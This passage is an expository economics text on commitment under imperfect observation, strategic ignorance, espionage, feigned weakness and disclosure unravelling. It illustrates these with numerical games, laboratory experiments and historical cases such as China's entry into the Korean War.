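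The same reasoning applies to the Baron if binding himself costs him something. Suppose he pays a lawyer 1 to draw up the penalty. The Countess receives his demand either way, and she sees evidence of the penalty that is misleading one time in a hundred. If she were sure that he had bound himself, she would pay even when the evidence was missing, so he could skip the penalty and save the lawyer's fee. In the only equilibrium where neither of them randomises, he does not bind himself and she does not pay. In another equilibrium, he binds himself about 92 per cent of the time, and she pays whenever she sees the evidence and 89 per cent of the time when she does not. He then expects about 8.9, compared with 9 if she could see the penalty perfectly.

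The Countess can therefore count on being safe from blackmail only if she makes the evidence misleading more than 7.5 per cent of the time. Above that rate, the only equilibrium is the one without blackmail.

### Paying to look

Often the follower can find out exactly what the leader did if she takes the trouble. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Várdy (2004) studied games in which she can pay a small cost to learn the leader's move for certain, and otherwise learns nothing. The leader does not see whether she looks. If neither player randomises, the leader's advantage disappears however small the cost is. She knows what he will do, so she does not pay to look, and he then has no reason to bake a large batch that she will not look at.

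Randomising changes the result here too. Let *e* be the cost of looking, and let *s* be the probability that the leader bakes a large batch. Looking lets the follower match her batch to his, for an average of 2*s* + 4(1 − *s*) = 4 − 2*s* before the cost. Without looking, she gets 3 − *s* from a small batch or 4 − 3*s* from a normal one. Looking therefore improves her payoff by 1 − *s* over a small batch and by *s* over a normal batch. It is worth the cost only if the leader is unpredictable enough that both *s* and 1 − *s* are at least *e*. If *e* is above 1/2, they cannot both be that large, so she never looks.

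A large batch gives the leader 1 less than a normal one if her choice stays the same. If she looks, a large batch also makes her switch from a normal batch to a small one, which adds 2 to his payoff. He is therefore willing to randomise only if she looks exactly half the time. For any *e* below 1/2, these conditions give three equilibria.

| Leader bakes large with probability | Follower looks | Follower's batch if she does not look | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
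|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Normal | 4 | 4 |
| 1 − *e* | Half the time | Small | 5 | 2 + *e* |
| *e* | Half the time | Normal | 4 | 4 − 3*e* |

If looking costs the follower 0.1, the leader bakes a large batch nine times in ten in the equilibrium that favours him. A follower who doesn't look bakes a small batch and expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. If she looks, she expects the same amount, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 = 2.1. A large batch always brings the leader 5. A normal batch brings him 4 if she looks and 6 if she doesn't, and she looks half the time, so it also averages 5. Neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, and the leader keeps the full advantage of moving first.

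When he also bakes mostly normal batches, the occasional large one does not help him. It brings him 5 if she looks and 3 if she does not, for an average of 4, the same as a normal batch.

The follower does best in the equilibrium in which she never looks, but she cannot reach it just by deciding not to look, because the leader would not see her decision. If he expects her to look half the time, he keeps baking large batches, and she is still best off with a small one. Not looking protects her only if he expects it. In the equilibrium that favours him, her payoff is 2 + *e*, so she gains from a higher looking cost. This is because he has to bake a normal batch more often to keep her willing to look, and she benefits from those batches.

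The equilibria with randomising may depend on the leader having few options. Morgan and Várdy showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that in many standard games where the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader, payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that players in these games choose from a continuous range, as when a firm can produce any quantity, and that under certain conditions such games have no equilibrium with randomising.

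But Morgan and Várdy found that the leader's advantage returns if players are not fully rational. One model of this is quantal-response equilibrium, in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. The form of the information also matters. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower buy a more or less precise signal of the leader's action and finds an equilibrium with randomised choices that fully preserves the value of commitment.

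### Doubt about the leader

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that the results against commitment are fragile because they require the follower to have no doubt about what the leader will do. In practice, the follower is rarely so sure of the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. If she has some doubt and his action matters to her, she has a reason to observe it, which gives him a reason to commit.

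Suppose we change the bakers' game slightly so that one leader in ten has a small oven and can bake only a normal batch. The others all bake large batches, and the neighbour is wrong 1 per cent of the time. When the neighbour reports a normal batch, the report is about 92 per cent likely to be true, so the follower believes it and bakes a normal batch herself. A leader with a big oven then expects 4.98 from a large batch and 4.02 from a normal one, so he bakes the large one without randomising. The same holds whenever small ovens are more common than mistaken reports. Maggi (1999), whose work Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer summarise, showed more generally that when leaders have private information and the noise is small, the outcome is close to the one with perfect observation, except possibly where different types of leader behave alike.

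The follower may also be unable to choose whether she sees the leader's move. If she happens to walk past his window with probability *p*, the earlier calculation still applies, and he should bake a large batch if *p* is above 1/2. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a similar game with different payoffs, in which the leader never commits if the follower's chance of seeing his move is below 2/3 and always does if it is above 3/4.

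These cutoffs depend on what the leader stands to gain and lose. If *G* is his gain from a commitment that the other player sees, and *L* is his loss from one that she does not see, he should commit himself when *p* is above

*L* / (*L* + *G*).

If the follower bakes a normal batch when she has not seen the baker's, *G* and *L* are both 1 for the baker, so the cutoff is 1/2. For the Baron, *G* is 10 and *L* is 100, so the cutoff is 10/11. A threat that would ruin the person who carries it out therefore needs a much more reliable channel than an ordinary business commitment, which makes it easier to defeat. The Countess needs to miss only a few letters, as long as the Baron knows she misses them.

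### Commitments that are only partly visible

An opponent may see only part of a commitment. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies this problem in security games, where a defender with limited resources protects several targets. Security agencies have used such models since 2007 to plan how to protect airports and assign air marshals to flights. The models usually assume that an attacker watches before acting, so the defender can build a reputation for following a particular randomised plan. However, the attacker may see only the uniformed guards and miss the hidden ones.

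In Conitzer's example, the defender chooses a row and the attacker a column, and the defender's payoff comes first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row *a* is the defender's best choice whatever the attacker does. If the attacker can observe nothing, he expects *a* and chooses B, and the defender gets 2. If he can observe everything, the defender can commit to playing *a* and *b* each half the time. The attacker is then willing to choose A, and the defender gets 6.5.

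Suppose instead that attackers can't tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. The defender can no longer persuade anyone that it will play *b*, because it could switch to *a* unnoticed and do better. It can still build a reputation for playing either *c* or *d* half the time. Its best plan is to play *a* and *d* equally often, while the attacker chooses A and B equally often. Against such an attacker, *c* and *d* both give the defender 2.5, so it has no reason to swap them secretly. It would do better by always playing *a*, but attackers would notice the change. On average it gets 3.5, which is better than with no commitment but far below 6.5.

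Some players do better if nobody sees their commitments. Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020), in *When showing your hand pays off*, study contests in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Before the contest, the weaker side may publicly commit some of its forces to one battlefield. The stronger side then either matches those forces or gives up that battlefield. In their two-player model, such a commitment never helps the weaker side.

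Suppose the stronger side has 2 units and the weaker side has 1, and they fight over two battlefields worth 1 each. A side's payoff is the value it wins minus the value it loses, and the stronger side wins ties. Each side must stay within its budget only on average, so it can send more forces to a battlefield on some occasions and fewer on others. Without an announcement, the stronger side wins each battlefield three times in four, and the weaker side's expected payoff is −1. If the weaker side publicly commits its only unit to one battlefield, the stronger side matches it there, sends its other unit to the undefended battlefield and wins both, leaving the weaker side with −2. The weaker side therefore benefits from hiding its plans, but the stronger side would gain nothing by refusing to look at them. Chandan and colleagues found cases with three players in which a public commitment helps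 the player who makes it, because the opponent may move its forces to its fight with the third player.

### What people do in experiments

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game had the same structure as the bakers' game, but the choices had neutral names and the payoffs were in German marks.

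| | Follower chooses small | Follower chooses normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses large** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses normal** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The experiment had 120 economics students in three groups of 40. In one group, the follower always learned the leader's true choice. In the other two, the follower received a signal of that choice, which was right 99 per cent of the time in one group and 90 per cent in the other. Each student kept the same role for five rounds and never played the same partner twice.

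Huck and Müller wanted the noise to be believable, so in the groups with noise they had the leader write his choice on a sticker and stick it inside an envelope. A draw from an urn of 100 numbered chips then determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong choice on the outside. The follower decided while the envelope was sealed, then opened it to see the leader's actual choice.

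The table gives the number of leaders, out of 20, who chose the large batch.

| Round | Signal always right | Signal 99% right | Signal 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

Contrary to Bagwell's equilibrium, the leaders in both groups with noise moved away from the normal batch. By the last round, almost every leader with a 99 per cent reliable signal was committing himself, a higher share than in the group with perfect information. Huck and Müller suspected that some leaders in the perfect-information group had become bored and wanted to try something else.

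The 10 per cent error rate discouraged leaders at first, so Huck and Müller ran another session at that rate with 22 new students and ten rounds. Of the 11 leaders, 3 chose the large batch in the first round and 9 did in each of the last three rounds. The other two later said they considered the normal choice less risky.

The followers' behaviour explains why. In Bagwell's equilibrium, they ignore the signal and always choose normal. In the sessions with noise, followers who saw a large-batch signal chose normal only about 8 per cent of the time. That was no more often than in the group with perfect information, where a few followers apparently wanted to punish leaders for taking the larger share.

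Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players may have reached the equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens. The leaders' choices fit it well, but the evidence on the followers is weaker. In that equilibrium, a follower who receives a signal of a normal batch still chooses small 49 per cent of the time if the error rate is 1 per cent, and 37.5 per cent of the time if it is 10 per cent. Over all the rounds with noise, followers received such a signal 102 times and chose small only 14 times. In the final rounds, which Huck and Müller used for their test, followers received only five such signals, too few to show whether they were playing the equilibrium.

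A simpler explanation is that most followers treated the signal as certain. With a 10 per cent error rate, a leader facing such followers expects 4.48 marks from the large choice and 3.52 from the normal one, so he soon learns to commit to the large one. The followers have little reason to change, because if every leader chooses large, a follower who trusts the signal loses 1.60 marks when it is wrong, or 0.16 per round on average.

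Bagwell's argument is therefore little practical help to someone hoping to defeat a commitment by adding a little noise. It works only if followers are so sure of the leader's choice that they disregard contrary evidence, and few of these students behaved that way. However, Huck and Müller gave each player only two choices, and thought that people with more choices might settle somewhere between the two predictions.

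The cost of seeing the leader's choice has a clearer effect. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that Morgan and Várdy (2004) tested games in which the follower could pay to see that choice. Leaders kept their advantage when the price was low but lost it when the price was high. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also cite two 2006 experiments in which the follower saw the leader's choice only with a certain probability. The leader's advantage tended to grow with that probability, roughly as the theory predicts.

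In these experiments, the follower could not show the leader that she would stay uninformed. Poulsen and Roos (2010) made this possible in a bargaining experiment. Two people made demands on a sum of money, one after the other, and the second could commit beforehand not to see the first demand. Someone who sees a large demand does best to settle for what is left, which encourages the first person to ask for a lot. Committing not to see the demand removes that encouragement. Participants learned to make this commitment, but it took them a long time.

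## Staying ignorant and hiding what one knows

The participants who could commit themselves not to see a demand may have been slow to do so because ignorance never helps a person who decides alone. Suppose Anna wins £10 if she correctly guesses the colour of a face-down card, which is as likely to be red as black. She wins £5 on average if she guesses blindly and £10 if she looks first. Looking cannot hurt her, because she can ignore what she saw and guess as she would have anyway. The same holds for anyone who reasons correctly and gets the information free, as long as nothing reacts to what she knows.

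Now suppose Ben also guesses, after hearing Anna's guess. If they name the same colour, each gets £3, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets £10 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Ben names the colour Anna didn't name, since an even chance of £10 is worth more than £3. Each of them then expects £5. When Ben watches Anna look at the card, he copies her guess, so each gets £3. Ignoring what she saw no longer protects her, because Ben copies her anyway. If she peeks without his noticing, he contradicts her as before, and she gets £10.

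*On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* attributes the difference to the competitors, who are part of a player's surroundings and may change when he investigates some other part.

### When more information cannot hurt

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that economists usually show information can do harm by comparing the equilibria of two different games, one in which a player has the information and one in which he does not. He argued that both situations have to be parts of a single compound game whose players have incomplete information. He then showed that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if his information becomes finer and nobody else's information changes.

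Ben's information does change when he watches Anna look, because he learns that she knows the colour. Neyman's condition holds only if he does not know whether she looked. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she did. To him, her guess then has a 55 per cent chance of being right. He expects £4.50 from contradicting her and £3 from copying her, so he contradicts her. Anna gets £10 if she looked and £5 on average if she did not. If he thinks the chance that she looked is above 40 per cent, he copies her, and she gets £3 in either case. In this version, looking never reduces what Anna gets, but Ben's suspicion that she looked can reduce it even if she did not.

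In some games, even open information is harmless. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player who learns more can still use whatever strategy guaranteed his payoff before. At the other extreme, *Positive value of information in games*, by Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, describes a class of games in which a single combination of payoffs is best for all the players and more information benefits everyone. The harm arises in games between these extremes, such as Chicken and blackmail, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

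Someone outside the game can profit from this. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven", who has information that matters to the players but does not play. They define his inducible set as the outcomes he can make the only Nash equilibrium of the resulting game by passing on information, and use it to derive a formula for what his information is worth. In the card game, a maven who had seen the card could charge Anna up to £5 to tell her its colour in secret. He could also charge her up to £2 *not* to tell her in front of Ben, since telling her publicly would reduce her expected winnings from £5 to £3.

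### Open and secret sight in Chicken

In Chicken, the information is about the opponent's move. Suppose the first driver chooses before the second and can make his choice final, for example by removing his steering wheel if he chooses to drive straight. The second driver's payoff depends on whether he can see the first driver's choice and whether the first driver knows he can.

If the first driver knows that the second will see his choice, he can expect the second to swerve when the steering wheel is gone. The first driver therefore dares and gets 1, and the second gets −1.

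If the second driver is known to be blind, the first cannot influence him by removing the steering wheel, so the game is again one of simultaneous moves. In the equilibrium where each driver dares one time in ten, the second driver's expected payoff is −0.1 whichever action he takes.

If the second driver can see but the first thinks he is blind, the first still dares only one time in ten. Nine times in ten, the second driver sees the first swerve, so he dares and gets 1. Otherwise he sees the first dare, so he swerves and gets −1. The second driver's average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

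| Second driver | First driver dares | Second driver's payoff | First driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees openly | Always | −1 | 1 |
| Is openly blind | One time in ten | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sees secretly | One time in ten | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Being able to see therefore raises the second driver's payoff by 0.9 as long as the first driver behaves as before. Once the first driver knows that the second can see, his reaction lowers that payoff by 1.8.

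The blind driver's payoff depends on which equilibrium the drivers reach. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and that their number may change with the players' information, so there is no well-defined way to compare play before and after the information changes. If both drivers expect the blind one to give way, he gets −1 and gains nothing from his blindness. If both expect him to dare, he gets 1, which is more than he would get by seeing in secret when the first driver randomises.

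### Proving that one does not know

A driver wants his opponent to think he is blind, whether or not he can see. Either kind of driver will therefore say he is blind, so the claim proves nothing. This endangers a driver who really is blind, because an opponent who does not believe him will dare, expecting him to swerve. If the blind driver still dares one time in ten, he averages −1.9. Even if he realises that nobody believes him and always swerves, he gets −1, so proof of his blindness is worth at least 0.9 to him.

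Such proof is hard to provide, because it is easy to pretend to know less than one does. The most reliable method is to act before the information exists. If the second driver seals his choice in an envelope and gives it to a referee before the first driver has chosen, he cannot be reacting to the first driver's choice. (If he can show the first driver what is in the envelope, he does better still, because he has then become the one who commits himself first.)

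Another method is to let a third party control the information. Huck and Müller did this by having each follower decide before opening the envelope that held the leader's true choice. The proof of ignorance then depends on the third party's honesty. A blindfold is weaker evidence, since its wearer may have looked earlier or be getting help from a friend at the roadside.

A record of mistakes is weak evidence of ignorance, because someone with secret knowledge can make some on purpose. The tennis player Andre Agassi noticed that Boris Becker stuck out his tongue just before serving, and that its position showed where the ball would go. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) quotes Agassi as saying that hiding his ability to read the serve was harder than returning it. He ignored the sign for most of the match and used it only on points that could decide the match.

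### Losing on purpose

Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, calculates how often such a player should hold back. In his model, a player always knows his opponent's move but wants her to think he is guessing. He earns one point for each correct guess, and she stops playing once his share of correct guesses exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is one half and she starts as if she had already seen one correct guess and three wrong ones. He can guess correctly three times in a row, after which she leaves. Or he can guess correctly twice and then alternate between wrong and right guesses, which keeps her playing forever. The second strategy is better for him if a point in the next round is worth more than about 62 per cent of a point now.

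Wang concedes that a real opponent would probably notice such a pattern. Bils and colleagues let the opponent adjust her behaviour to her suspicions. In each round of their model, a Target learns whether the state is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, and sends a message about it. Sending a false message lowers her payoff. A Spy, who may or may not be able to hear the message, then picks a number between 0 and 1. He loses the square of the distance between his number and the true state, while she wants that distance to be large. A Spy who hears nothing always picks 1/2 and loses 0.25, so any other number proves that he is listening.

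Suppose the Target loses 0.2 whenever she sends a false message. If she thinks the chance that the Spy is listening is at most 20 per cent, she always tells the truth. A listening Spy then picks the true state and loses nothing in that round, but she now knows he is listening. From then on, she tells the truth only 60 per cent of the time, and he loses 0.24 per round, almost as much as if he heard nothing. Her loss rises from 0.25 to 0.36 per round, partly because of her false messages.

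If she is much more suspicious at the start, a listening Spy sometimes picks 1/2 on purpose. Each quiet round reassures her. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is listening, one quiet round lowers it to 37.5 per cent or less. She then sends more true messages, which tempts him more to use one. Several quiet rounds therefore do not prove that nobody is listening. But once her suspicion is down to 20 per cent, a listening Spy would certainly strike, so one more quiet round does prove it. In this model, a player can show his ignorance by passing up an opportunity that any informed player would take.

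### Being known to spy

The Spy in that model is slightly better off when exposed than if he had never listened. In other games, a player whose opponent knows about his spying does worse than one who cannot spy at all. *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies two players who choose their strategies before play begins, when one of them can buy noisy information about the other's choice. In Wang's summary, the spy gains from knowing his opponent's strategy, but an opponent who is aware of the spying can commit to a strategy and gain a first-mover advantage.

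Suppose an entrant is thinking of opening a shop in a town where a chain already has one. If he stays out, he gets 0 and the chain gets 3. If he opens and the chain shares the market, each gets 1. If he opens and the chain starts a price war, he loses 1 and the chain gets 0. Without spying, he opens his shop and the chain shares the market, because 1 is better than 0. But if the chain's owner knows that he reads her orders to her managers, she can issue a binding order to start a price war if he opens. He reads it and stays out. Even if spying is free, he gets 0 instead of 1, because his spying gave the owner a way to show him her commitment.

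If spying costs the entrant 0.1 and the owner cannot detect it, there is an equilibrium in which one owner in ten orders a price war, and the entrant spies a third of the time and otherwise opens without checking. His expected payoff is 0.8 whether or not he spies, which is less than the 1 he would get if everyone knew he could not spy. In the 1998 version of their paper, Solan and Yariv similarly found that some incumbents fight and others accommodate when spying costs little enough.

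The published version adds that, in such chain-store games, players use espionage only if the spied-on player's ability to commit would change the payoffs. It also reports that in games where each player has two actions, the spy treats his information as certain even though it may be wrong. Most of Huck and Müller's followers treated their signals the same way.

Who benefits from more accurate spying can depend on whether both sides know how accurate it is. Wang describes a model by Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano (2014) in which an established firm can expand its capacity to keep out a rival, and the rival has a noisy source of intelligence about whether it does. If both firms know how accurate the source is, the established firm benefits from the spying, and its benefit grows with the source's accuracy. If only the rival knows, greater accuracy benefits the rival.

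In a zero-sum contest, openly spying on the enemy does not backfire in this way, so the other side has a stronger reason to obstruct the spying. In *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2024) analyses a version of matching pennies in which two commanders each prepare one of two plans and then receive a scouting report on the other's. Either can withdraw and prepare again, so they fight only when both reports look favourable. Suppose one commander's reports are right three times in four and the other's two times in three. The better-informed commander wins when his own report is right and his enemy's is wrong, with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. He loses when his report is wrong and his enemy's is right, with probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, so he wins three out of five of the battles they fight.

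The better commander's enemy can respond with decoys, such as inflatable tanks. If decoys that point to the wrong plan replace one report in three, reports that were right 3/4 of the time are now right only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time, which is no better than guessing. If decoys replace more than a third of the reports, some must point to the true plan, or the better commander could gain by believing the opposite of what he sees.

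### Choosing to see less

A person who wants to learn something from others may also gain by limiting what she sees. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of an executive who has to decide whether to close a branch of her firm. Two thirds of such branches are viable. She gets a payoff of 1 for keeping a viable branch open or closing an unviable one, and 0 otherwise. Only the branch manager knows whether his branch is viable. He would like to invest in new equipment only if it is viable, but he cares more about keeping the branch open.

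If the executive sees whether a branch manager invests, she learns nothing from his decision. She would close any branch whose manager revealed that it was not viable, so the managers of bad branches copy those of good ones. She therefore keeps every branch open and is right two thirds of the time.

Now suppose the executive sees only the reports of a neutral middle manager. The middle manager reports "fine" if the branch manager invests. If the branch manager does not invest, the middle manager reports "bad" half the time and "fine" half the time. The branch manager of a bad branch gets 2 if he invests and the branch stays open. If he does not invest, he gets 3 if it stays open and 1 if it closes, which also averages 2, so he is willing to act honestly. The executive closes every branch reported "bad" and is now right in five cases out of six.

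Whitmeyer shows that restricting what a receiver sees works as well as a binding promise about how she will respond to each message, provided she has at most two actions and cares about messages only for the information they contain. In the example of the branches, she could achieve the same effect by binding herself to close only half of those that do not invest. Without a binding promise or a restricted view, she would be tempted to close all of them.

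The restriction works only if the branch managers believe it is real. If the executive secretly asked the middle manager what he had seen, she could close every bad branch and be right every time, until the branch managers found out. Her chance of being right is 2/3 if she openly sees everything, 5/6 if she openly limits her view, and 1 if she only pretends to limit it. These three options rank in the same order in Chicken.

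### Ignorant bargainers in the laboratory

Ignorance can also serve as an excuse. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013) tested this in *Strategic Ignorance in Ultimatum Bargaining*, using a game in which a proposer makes an offer and neither player gets anything if the responder rejects it. The proposer chose between two offers, one of which always paid him more. A random draw decided whether that offer was better or worse for the responder than the other one. The responder always knew the result of the draw, while the proposer knew it in one treatment but not in another.

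Responders accepted almost every offer from proposers who did not know the result, even offers that were bad for them, so these proposers earned more. This suggests that many responders were more willing to punish a bad offer if the proposer knew it was bad.

In further treatments, proposers could choose to remain ignorant of the draw. This tended to benefit them, especially when the responder could not be sure that the ignorance was chosen, even though one might expect responders to punish the choice, at least after a bad offer. The experimenters controlled what each proposer saw, so a responder could believe them when they said that a proposer did not know the draw. Outside a laboratory, a responder would often have only the proposer's own claim that he did not know.

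### China's hidden army in Korea

A player who hides his strength gives up the chance to deter anyone with it. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) illustrates this with the Korean War. By the end of September 1950, the North Korean army had collapsed, and the United States had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel or go on to unify the country. China threatened to intervene. The Americans looked for the preparations that a serious threat would require and found almost none. In late November, their Far East Command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops.

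China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched along mountain roads and hid during the day. If a unit had to move in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who did not. On 24 November, General MacArthur launched an offensive that was supposed to end the war by Christmas, but a mass Chinese counterattack defeated it.

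Schelling found it hard to explain why China kept its entry into the Korean War secret. If China had wanted to protect its border, entering early and openly might have persuaded the United Nations forces to settle for what they had already won. The surprise attack had great tactical advantages but could not deter anyone.

In Slantchev's model, one side, which may be weak or strong, demands a share of a prize. If the other side refuses, it decides whether to buy extra arms, and then they fight. The extra arms are worth their price only against a strong enemy. If the first side is strong, it therefore wants to seem strong while they bargain but weak if they fight.

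Suppose the prize is worth 1, war costs each side 0.05, and the extra arms cost her another 0.1. If he is weak, he wins 20 per cent of wars, or 15 per cent if she arms. If he is strong, he wins 90 per cent, or 60 per cent if she arms. She initially thinks he is equally likely to be weak or strong. The table shows his two options when he is strong, in one of the model's equilibria.

| Strong side's demand | Chance that she refuses | His chance of winning the war | His expected payoff |
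|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, which reveals his strength | 88% | 60%, because she arms | 0.574 |
| 0.39, the same as a weak side's | 40% | 90%, because she does not arm | 0.574 |

The small demand gets him less if she accepts, but he makes up for it in the wars he fights against an unprepared enemy. In this equilibrium, he makes the small demand one time in four. She then puts the chance that anyone making it is strong at 20 per cent, the point at which arming becomes worthwhile. If strong sides feigned weakness more often, she would arm after small demands too, and they would lose the surprise.

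The Korean case shows that a government may conceal its strength even though this weakens its threats, and that the surprise can be very effective. It does not show that China's leaders reasoned as the model assumes, or how often concealment is the better choice. Slantchev designed the model with this case in mind, so its fit with the case is not independent evidence. Historians also disagree about the facts of the case. Some believe China wanted to fight, and others believe its threats were credible and the Americans wrongly dismissed them. Slantchev rejects both views. He also notes that if China's preparations had been visible, American air power might have destroyed its army before it reached the front. China may therefore have been unable to display enough troops to deter an attack without losing them.

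## Treating silence as if it were knowledge

China's hidden army surprised the Americans in 1950 because they took the lack of visible preparations as a sign that few troops were there. But an enemy who can hide his troops will leave the roads looking empty however many he has, so a cautious general might plan for the largest army the enemy could hide.

Someone who treats silence as hiding the worst news gives the other side no reason to stay silent. The Countess, for instance, could presume that every Baron knew her policy unless he proved otherwise. Economists have studied this reply to the withholding argument mainly in markets, where sellers know more than buyers about the goods. Courts use versions of this reply when a defendant says he did not know something.

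### Why a seller's silence can reveal the worst

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, introduced the argument that economists now call unravelling. In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

In a simple example, five sellers each have one machine, with qualities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each seller has a certificate that proves his machine's quality. He can't forge a better one, but he can withhold the one he has.

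| Sellers still silent | Average quality | Who gains by showing his certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

At the end, only the seller of the worst machine is silent, and buyers pay him 1. He would get the same by showing his certificate, so withholding it gains him nothing. Buyers only have to value the silent sellers' machines correctly at each step, and the better sellers then disclose because they get a higher price. Buyers don't have to punish silence or commit to anything.

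The process can stop early if disclosure is costly. If showing a certificate costs 0.6, the sellers of 5, 4 and 3 still disclose in turn. The seller of 2 then stays silent, because with only the last two sellers silent, saying nothing brings 1.5 and disclosing would leave 1.4.

The argument also requires buyers to know that every seller has a certificate. The dean in Hart and colleagues' example could not assume this about his professors, some of whom had no letter to show.

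### When the silent person may know nothing

In the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 model of this problem, a person who stays silent may have nothing to disclose, and nobody else can tell whether they do.

A seller has a product whose quality is equally likely to be 0 or 10. He knows the quality half the time, and he can prove what he knows but cannot prove that he knows nothing. A seller who knows the quality is 10 proves it and gets 10, while one who knows it is 0 stays silent, so buyers cannot tell him from a seller who doesn't know.

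Out of every four sellers, on average one has good news, one has bad news and two know nothing. The last three stay silent. Their products are worth 0, 5 and 5 on average, so buyers pay each of them the average of 10/3, or about 3.33. The seller with bad news gains that amount by withholding it. Buyers break even on average. The two ignorant sellers bear the loss, each getting about 1.67 less than the 5 their products are worth on average.

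The gain from silence shrinks gradually as more sellers become informed. If a share *p* of them know their product's quality, silence is worth 10(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*).

| Share of sellers who know the quality | Value of silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.74 |
| 50% | 3.33 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.10 |

Buyers who know that almost every seller has tested his product can therefore treat silence as nearly the worst news. When half of sellers are informed, this would be a mistake, because two out of three silent sellers are honest. A buyer who refused to pay silent sellers anything would remove the reward for hiding bad news, but she would also turn away products worth 3.33 on average. A competitor who offered 2 for them would profit. In a market, buyers will therefore keep refusing to pay silent sellers only if something binds them to it.

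The problem would be solved if the ignorant sellers could prove that they had never tested their products. They would get 5, and buyers would know that any seller who was still silent had bad news.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines how persuasion changes when the listener does not know how much the speaker knows. The paper mentions Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives as a witness were still unclear about ten years later. Someone judging such a witness is unsure of the facts and of whether the witness knows them, so unravelling no longer works.

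The Countess cannot rely on unravelling, because it begins when the person with the most favourable facts proves them. For a Baron facing her exception, the most favourable fact is that he does not know her policy, and he cannot prove that. If she presumes that every Baron knew, she refuses the ignorant ones along with the rest.

### A duty to disclose can stop people from testing

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that requiring sellers to disclose what they know can have the opposite of the intended effect when sellers decide for themselves whether to test. In its model, sellers test and disclose when disclosure is voluntary, but may not when it is mandatory.

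The five machines can illustrate the paradox. Suppose each seller does not know at first which machine he has, but can pay 0.1 for a test to find out. Buyers cannot see whether he has tested.

If sellers have no duty to disclose and buyers believe that nobody tests, buyers pay 3 for an unlabelled machine. A seller can then test in secret, reveal a quality of 4 or 5, and hide anything lower. He gets 3, 3, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, which averages 3.6, or 3.5 after the cost of the test. Every seller would do this, so buyers cannot go on paying 3. Once buyers expect everyone to have tested, the price of an unlabelled machine falls as before until every seller tests and discloses, and each averages 2.9 after the cost of the test.

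Now suppose a law requires sellers to publish every test result, good or bad, and inspectors can enforce it. An unlabelled machine is then one that nobody has tested, so buyers pay 3 for it. A seller who tests averages 3 minus the cost of the test, or 2.9, so he does better not to test. Even if the test were free, he would gain nothing by it on average, and he might prefer a certain price of 3 to a gamble.

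This is the withholding argument in a market. The duty applies only to what a seller knows, so he can avoid it by not finding out. The law also helps him do this by giving buyers a reason to believe that a silent seller is ignorant, which turns a claim of ignorance that anyone could make into open ignorance. If inspectors could not detect secret tests, buyers could no longer take silence as a sign of ignorance, and sellers would again gain by testing and hiding the bad results.

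Whether the lost information matters depends on what people would do with it. Without a test, a fault that the seller could have repaired cheaply remains. But Matthews and Postlewaite also describe conditions in which buyers and firms agree that buyers are better off not knowing a product's quality when they buy it. This happens when the information arrives too late to change production and money is worth more to people who have a better product. If buyers know the quality, those who get the best products pay the most and have less money left to spend, whereas everyone pays the same if they do not know it.

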